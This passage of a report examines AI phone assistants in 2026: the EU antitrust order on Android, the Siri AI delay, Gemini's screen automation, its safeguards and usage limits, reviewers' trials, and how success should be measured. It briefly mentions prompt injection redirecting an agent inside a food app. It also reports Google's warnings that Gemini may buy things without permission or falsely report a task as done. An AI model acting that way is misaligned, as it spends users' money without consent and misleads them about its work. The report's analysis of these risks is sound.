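Google opposes the entire order. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's argument that Android is already open to other services and that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass safety protections. On 28 September 2026, Google and its parent company Alphabet asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26. The deadlines still apply unless the court suspends them.

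Even if Google loses, app makers may still be able to keep assistants out. The order is addressed to Google, and it opens AppFunctions only for tasks developers have chosen to offer. For screen automation, the Commission stresses the user's consent, but its explanation doesn't require a shop or bank to accept an assistant's taps. A company could still respond with a verification puzzle or a logout, as happened to Doubao's users.

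The July order doesn't cover iPhones, where the DMA has led to a different dispute. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would not include Siri AI, its new assistant, in the EU versions of iOS 27 and iPadOS 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blamed the law and said regulators had rejected its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. The Commission denied that the DMA prevented the launch and said the delay was Apple's decision, according to Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the EU's technology commissioner on 30 June, but the two sides still gave conflicting accounts in August, according to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026).

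## Assistants in real use: product terms, reviewers' trials and user studies

In March 2026, Google began rolling out screen automation for Gemini, which lets phone owners give the assistant errands to do in apps that allow it. The feature is still in beta, and Google publishes rules and warnings for it. Several reviewers have tried it on their own errands. Their trials are small and informal, but they include things that most benchmarks leave out, such as the reviewer's past orders and a delivery address left over from a trip.

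### How Gemini's screen automation works

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists "Add milk and eggs to my grocery cart" among its sample requests. Gemini may first ask for details and show the user a plan. It then uses the grocery app in a virtual window, and the user can watch or stop it through a notification. When the cart is ready, the user checks it and pays.

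The app runs on the phone, but software in the cloud chooses each tap, scroll and keystroke, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*. Citing Google's privacy page, 林 (2026) reports in *外媒實測Gemini在Pixel 10代辦* that trained reviewers may look at the screenshots sent to the cloud if the user has left Gemini's history setting on.

The window also limits what a mistake can affect. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), which announced the beta, promises that Gemini can reach only certain apps and not the rest of the phone. That should keep an agent misdirected by a prompt injection in a food app out of the user's banking app. The agent can still do harm inside the food app, and the help page gives a changed delivery address as an example.

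The feature has spread quickly. The table combines Google's February announcement with the later accounts by Shroff (2026), in *3 Google updates from Galaxy Unpacked 2026*, Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*, and Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*:

| 2026 | Countries | Main phones | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | US, South Korea | Galaxy S26, Pixel 10 | 6 |
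| July | US, South Korea | Samsung's new folding phones added | More than 40 |
| November | UK, India and Japan added | Pixel 11 included | 114 on Google's list |

Pixel owners in South Korea still can't use it. Everywhere, the user must be an adult with a personal Google account.

Google had named only a few of the supported apps, but Siddiqui found the full list on Android phones, which download it from Google's servers. Gemini can operate only apps that are on this list and carry the right security certificate, so it can't operate an unofficial copy. The list had 106 apps on 10 November and 114 two days later. A test version of Android had another 20.

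Gemini could not yet automate some apps on the list, including Microsoft Word and Outlook. How useful the list is also depends on which apps a person uses. In India it includes the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their competitors Swiggy and Zepto, so Gemini can't help someone order groceries from Zepto, however good the model is.

### Daily limits

In April 2026, Google allowed five screen-automation requests a day without a subscription, and 12, 20 or 120 a day on paid plans that had launched at $7.99, $19.99 and $249.99 a month respectively. Five requests would cover most people's rides and takeaway meals, but would be too few for someone who finds a touchscreen hard to use and wants the assistant to operate apps all day.

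These numbers may be out of date. In May, Google moved Gemini to limits based on how much computing each request uses. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. The new rules give multiples for each plan but no separate figure for screen automation, although the June version of the help page still mentioned a daily limit on requests. 林 reports that, as of late November, people without a subscription could still use the feature within limits.

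### Handing control back to the user

According to the help page, Gemini may pause so the user can take over when an app needs a password or payment details, when it's time to sign in or create an account, and when a transaction is ready to complete. For some other actions, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, it is meant to ask for approval and then act itself.

Users can also step in without being asked. Shroff describes users correcting one detail mid-task and then letting Gemini finish. It isn't clear that this works on every phone. On 28 November, 林 found a note on the help page that Pixel 10 users could stop a task but could not yet take control in the task window. But *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026), published a day earlier, describes a choice between stopping and taking over on that phone. Google may have been changing the feature at the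 time, or the note may have been out of date.

Being able to take over a task, rather than only stop it, matters when something goes wrong halfway. If Gemini is filling a grocery cart and the app requires a sign-in, the user might sign in and let Gemini carry on. Without that option, the user has to stop the task, open the app, sign in and start again.

Google also warns that Gemini may:

- misunderstand an instruction or press the wrong button or item
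- buy something without permission
- put the wrong quantity in the cart or leave an item out
- report that a task is done when it isn't, or when it could have done more
- ask the user to take over a step it can normally do itself

Google lists these errors as possible but does not say how often they occur. The list still shows that false completions remain a recognised problem in a product people can buy, and that safeguards at the payment step may fail. Google makes the user responsible for whatever Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. It advises people to monitor their tasks and to avoid using the feature in emergencies or for tasks involving sensitive information.

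### Reviewers' trials

The most detailed early trial is by a reviewer at the technology site The Verge. Johnson, in *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*, spent five days using the feature on a Pixel 10 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra soon after launch. In November, Siddiqui ordered a meal on a Galaxy S26 Ultra to check that the apps on the hidden list worked, and Singh tried three apps on a Pixel 10. Both write for Android Authority, a site about Android phones. These are the main errands they describe, with some details of Singh's trial from 林:

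| Reviewer | Errand | What Gemini did | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Chicken teriyaki dinner, Uber Eats | Prepared the order in about nine minutes after a couple of wrong turns | Checked and placed the order |
| Johnson | Ride to catch a flight the next day, Uber | Suggested departure times, then set up the ride in about three minutes | Helped it find the flight and chose a time |
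| Siddiqui | Restaurant meal, Zomato | Found the dish and chose the right portion | Left to make the payment |
| Singh | Prices for a ride to the airport, Uber | Listed the options and reported no surge pricing | Only asked for the information |
| Singh | Groceries, Blinkit | Filled a cart but chose some wrong or unwanted products | Gave further instructions |
| Singh | Repeat of an old coffee order, Zomato | At one point added everything from the old order | Gave further instructions |

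Gemini handled some problems that stop simpler software. The teriyaki restaurant sold chicken in half portions, so Gemini added two. When Johnson asked it to schedule a ride, Gemini recognized that Uber's app calls this "reserve". In Siddiqui's trial, it first had to get out of a screen about dark mode that was unrelated to food.

When a reviewer requested a ride to the airport in an earlier Verge trial, excerpted in Briefly's *Gemini's task automation is here and it's wild*, Gemini also sensibly asked which airport, and it skipped an optional question about the airline. Agents in the tests of incomplete requests asked questions too rarely, but a missing airport is easier to notice than a missing grocery preference.

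The mistakes resemble those in the benchmarks. In Johnson's dinner order, Gemini had trouble finding a side of greens plainly visible on the menu. In Singh's trial, it scrolled a time picker too far, an error Alibaba's team had also seen a general model make repeatedly on real phones. The coffee error came from an unclear request. "Repeat my order" could mean the coffee or everything bought with it, and Gemini chose the larger order. 林 suggests requesting one coffee from the last order, excluding the other items, and telling Gemini to ask the user what to do if the coffee is out of stock. Singh got better grocery choices by telling Gemini to go by past purchases.

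These errors did little damage because the reviewers saw the cart before paying. The same check would help less with a task that leaves nothing to review, such as watching for a cancelled booking.

Johnson saw outright failures only a couple of times, usually within the first minute or two. In one case the app needed permission to use the phone's location, and in another it still had a delivery address in Nevada, where Johnson had last used it. These failures had little to do with choosing the right button. Gemini explained the problems poorly, so Johnson had to work them out, but restarting the task then worked. A benchmark might exclude such runs as environment errors or avoid them by preparing the account beforehand.

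### How much the trials can show

Johnson made very few corrections to finished orders and never saw Gemini place one by itself. This is reassuring, but a few trials can't rule out a fairly common fault. Johnson doesn't say how many errands the five days included. If there were 20 with no unauthorised purchases, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a fault that common has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 20 independent attempts (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 clean attempts.

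The reviewers' choice of errands probably also makes Gemini look more reliable than it is. Brooks (2026) writes in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* that Google spent months tuning the feature on popular food and ride apps, and the reviewers tried the same kinds of app. Tran and colleagues found that agents often do much worse at the same task in a different app. Success at ordering dinner is therefore weak evidence that Gemini will work reliably in the shopping and travel apps Google has since added.

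Technology reviewers are also unusual users. They know how apps work, watch for errors, and can tell a missing location permission from a broken assistant. Someone less familiar with phones might have given up where Johnson changed a setting and tried again. But reviewers look for weak points, while ordinary users may stick to a few errands that work.

The November trials don't show how much the feature has improved since March, because the phones, apps and errands differ. Repeating Johnson's teriyaki order each month would show progress better than trying new errands.

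### Whether delegating saves time

Nine minutes is a long time to order dinner, and Johnson judged Gemini slower than almost anyone doing the same job by hand. But it works in the background, so the user's own time matters more than the length of the run. A rough formula is

time saved = m − a − (f × r),

where m is the time the errand takes by hand, a is the time spent asking, answering questions, checking and paying, f is the share of runs that need repair, and r is the average time a repair takes.

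In a hypothetical example, ordering dinner takes four minutes by hand, or a minute and a half of the user's attention with an assistant. If one run in five needs a five-minute repair, the assistant saves an average of a minute and a half per order, and if half the runs need one, it saves nothing. Failures can therefore cancel the benefit of automating a short errand.

If a user follows Google's advice to monitor tasks and watches the whole nine-minute run, the order takes at least five minutes more of their time than ordering by hand. Checking only the finished cart is quicker and catches a wrong dish, but it can miss mistakes made along the way, such as a setting Gemini changed. Johnson also says that a person in a hurry for a ride should order it by hand.

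Most of these apps are already easy for most people to use, as Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* notes, so the time saved on a single ride is small. The benefit could be much larger for long, repetitive errands, such as Brooks's example of turning a grocery list in a notes app into a cart. It could also be larger for people with a motor impairment who need 15 minutes for an order that takes others four. But they would benefit only if they could easily review the cart and take over, and a blind user would need both steps to work with a screen reader. The reviewers' timings can't replace tests with these users.

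### Connectors and screen automation in one product

Gemini also has connectors, which Google calls Connected Apps. According to the help page, if Gemini can do a task through a connected app, it uses the connection. Sameer Samat, who leads Android at Google, told Johnson that Gemini works through the screen when an app has neither AppFunctions nor a connection through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools.

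Singh compared connectors with screen automation in everyday use. Google's own services, such as Gmail and Sheets, worked "absolutely perfectly" through connectors. Singh was less impressed by other companies' connectors, and found screen automation in other apps surprisingly less frustrating. This is one person's judgement, across different apps and errands, but it goes against the usual expectation that connectors work more smoothly.

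One possible explanation is that these connectors cover too little of what people ask for. According to Google's help page, screen automation doesn't work in apps available as Connected Apps, so Gemini can't operate the app through its screen when the connector lacks a function. A company that releases a connector with few functions could therefore leave its users with an assistant that does less than before, though its developers would find the supported actions easier to test.

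### Apple's Siri and other phone makers' assistants

Apple took a different approach with Siri AI. Apple (2026) describes an assistant that can find things in the user's messages, emails and photos, such as a restaurant a friend recommended, and carry out more actions in apps. It can also find other companies' content if their developers link it to the phone's search system. Siri acts through App Intents, which are functions that developers supply, so it can't attempt an errand if no developer has supplied a function for it.

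Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, a review of the test version, found it much better than the old Siri at using context, but its actions across apps worked only in Apple's own apps. The review judged it far less capable than Gemini. *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that Apple uses Gemini-based models to help run the new Siri, so part of that difference probably comes from Siri's limited access to other companies' apps rather than from the model.

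*The New Siri AI*, a blogger's account, calls Siri competent at performing actions on the phone, with some bugs and odd behaviour in unusual cases. A July column in MacStories expressed more disappointment, but its author was used to desktop agents such as Claude Code and Codex and found Apple's models far weaker than the models those agents use.

Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* reports that when the reviewer gave Siri an image, the app showed neither a thumbnail nor a confirmation, so the reviewer uploaded the same image several times. If an assistant doesn't show that a request has worked, users may repeat it, which could be expensive when the request is an order or a payment.

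These reviews cover a beta, and Apple may have fixed some of the problems since. They are better evidence of general impressions than of reliability, because none of the findings above includes a count of successful and failed requests. Apple seems to want an assistant that can do more. In November, *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* (Pandey, 2026) reported job listings for an agent that completes complex tasks. The listings show that Apple plans to build such an agent, but they don't show that it has a product yet.

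Samsung's phones run Gemini's screen automation, but Samsung also has its own assistant feature, Cross App Actions, which arrived with the Galaxy S25 in 2025. According to Tom's Guide, it too began with the phone's native apps. Owners of ByteDance's Doubao phone reported dependable results mainly in the makers' own apps and a few others. A company can adapt its apps and assistant to each other, and it has no reason to block its own assistant. Good results in a phone maker's own apps are therefore a poor guide to how well its assistant will work in a shop's or bank's app.

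### Having an assistant and delegating to it

Announcements often include very large figures for how many people can use an assistant. Google made a different agent, Gemini Tasks, free in six countries on 17 November 2026, as Woodward announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026). Steele's *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (2026) reports that the agent can phone businesses, make appointments and buy things, and that only subscribers could use it before then. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that the free version was rolling out to "hundreds of millions of people".

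That is the number of people Google is offering the agent to, and it doesn't show how many have tried it, how many use it weekly or how often it works. It also doesn't measure screen automation, which needs a recent phone and a supported app. Even people with the right phone may not have the feature yet. Singh found no setting for it and could check only by asking Gemini to do something in a supported app.

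Woodward's own examples are successes chosen by the company. In one, Gemini phoned two car dealers at once and booked a service appointment in under five minutes. In another, it bought a phone charger and found a discount code worth $10. An executive's best examples show that the agent can do these tasks, but not how often it succeeds.

Google's announcements of February, May and July 2026 list phones, apps and types of tasks. They do not report what share of requests the assistant completes, how often it makes errors or how often users take over. These figures would be more useful than the number of supported apps, if Google explained how it measured them.

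Success is harder to measure in real use than in a benchmark because nobody has written down the right result in advance. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests to prepare an order, users place 750 of the orders, 100 users change their minds after seeing the price, and 150 runs fail. The company could report a success rate of 75%, or 83% if it leaves out the people who changed their minds. But if users had to correct 120 of the placed orders and missed a mistake in another 30, the assistant handled only 600 of the remaining 900 requests correctly without help, or 67%. The 30 unnoticed mistakes would not show up in the company's records unless somebody complained.

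A user study could measure some of this directly. Participants would record what they wanted before each request and check the result afterwards, and researchers would log the time each person spent on questions, corrections and takeovers. *FingerTip 20K* recorded people's intentions but not an agent's work, and the volunteers in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues did not risk their own money.

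Such a study would need to run for weeks, because people's behaviour changes with experience. Some will learn which errands work and phrase their requests more carefully, as Singh did with groceries. Others will stop checking the cart after a run of correct orders, or stop using the assistant after a wrong one. Engadget expects most people to abandon an inconsistent assistant after a single try. If so, the success rate among regular users would rise even if the assistant didn't improve, because many people whose requests had failed would have stopped using it.
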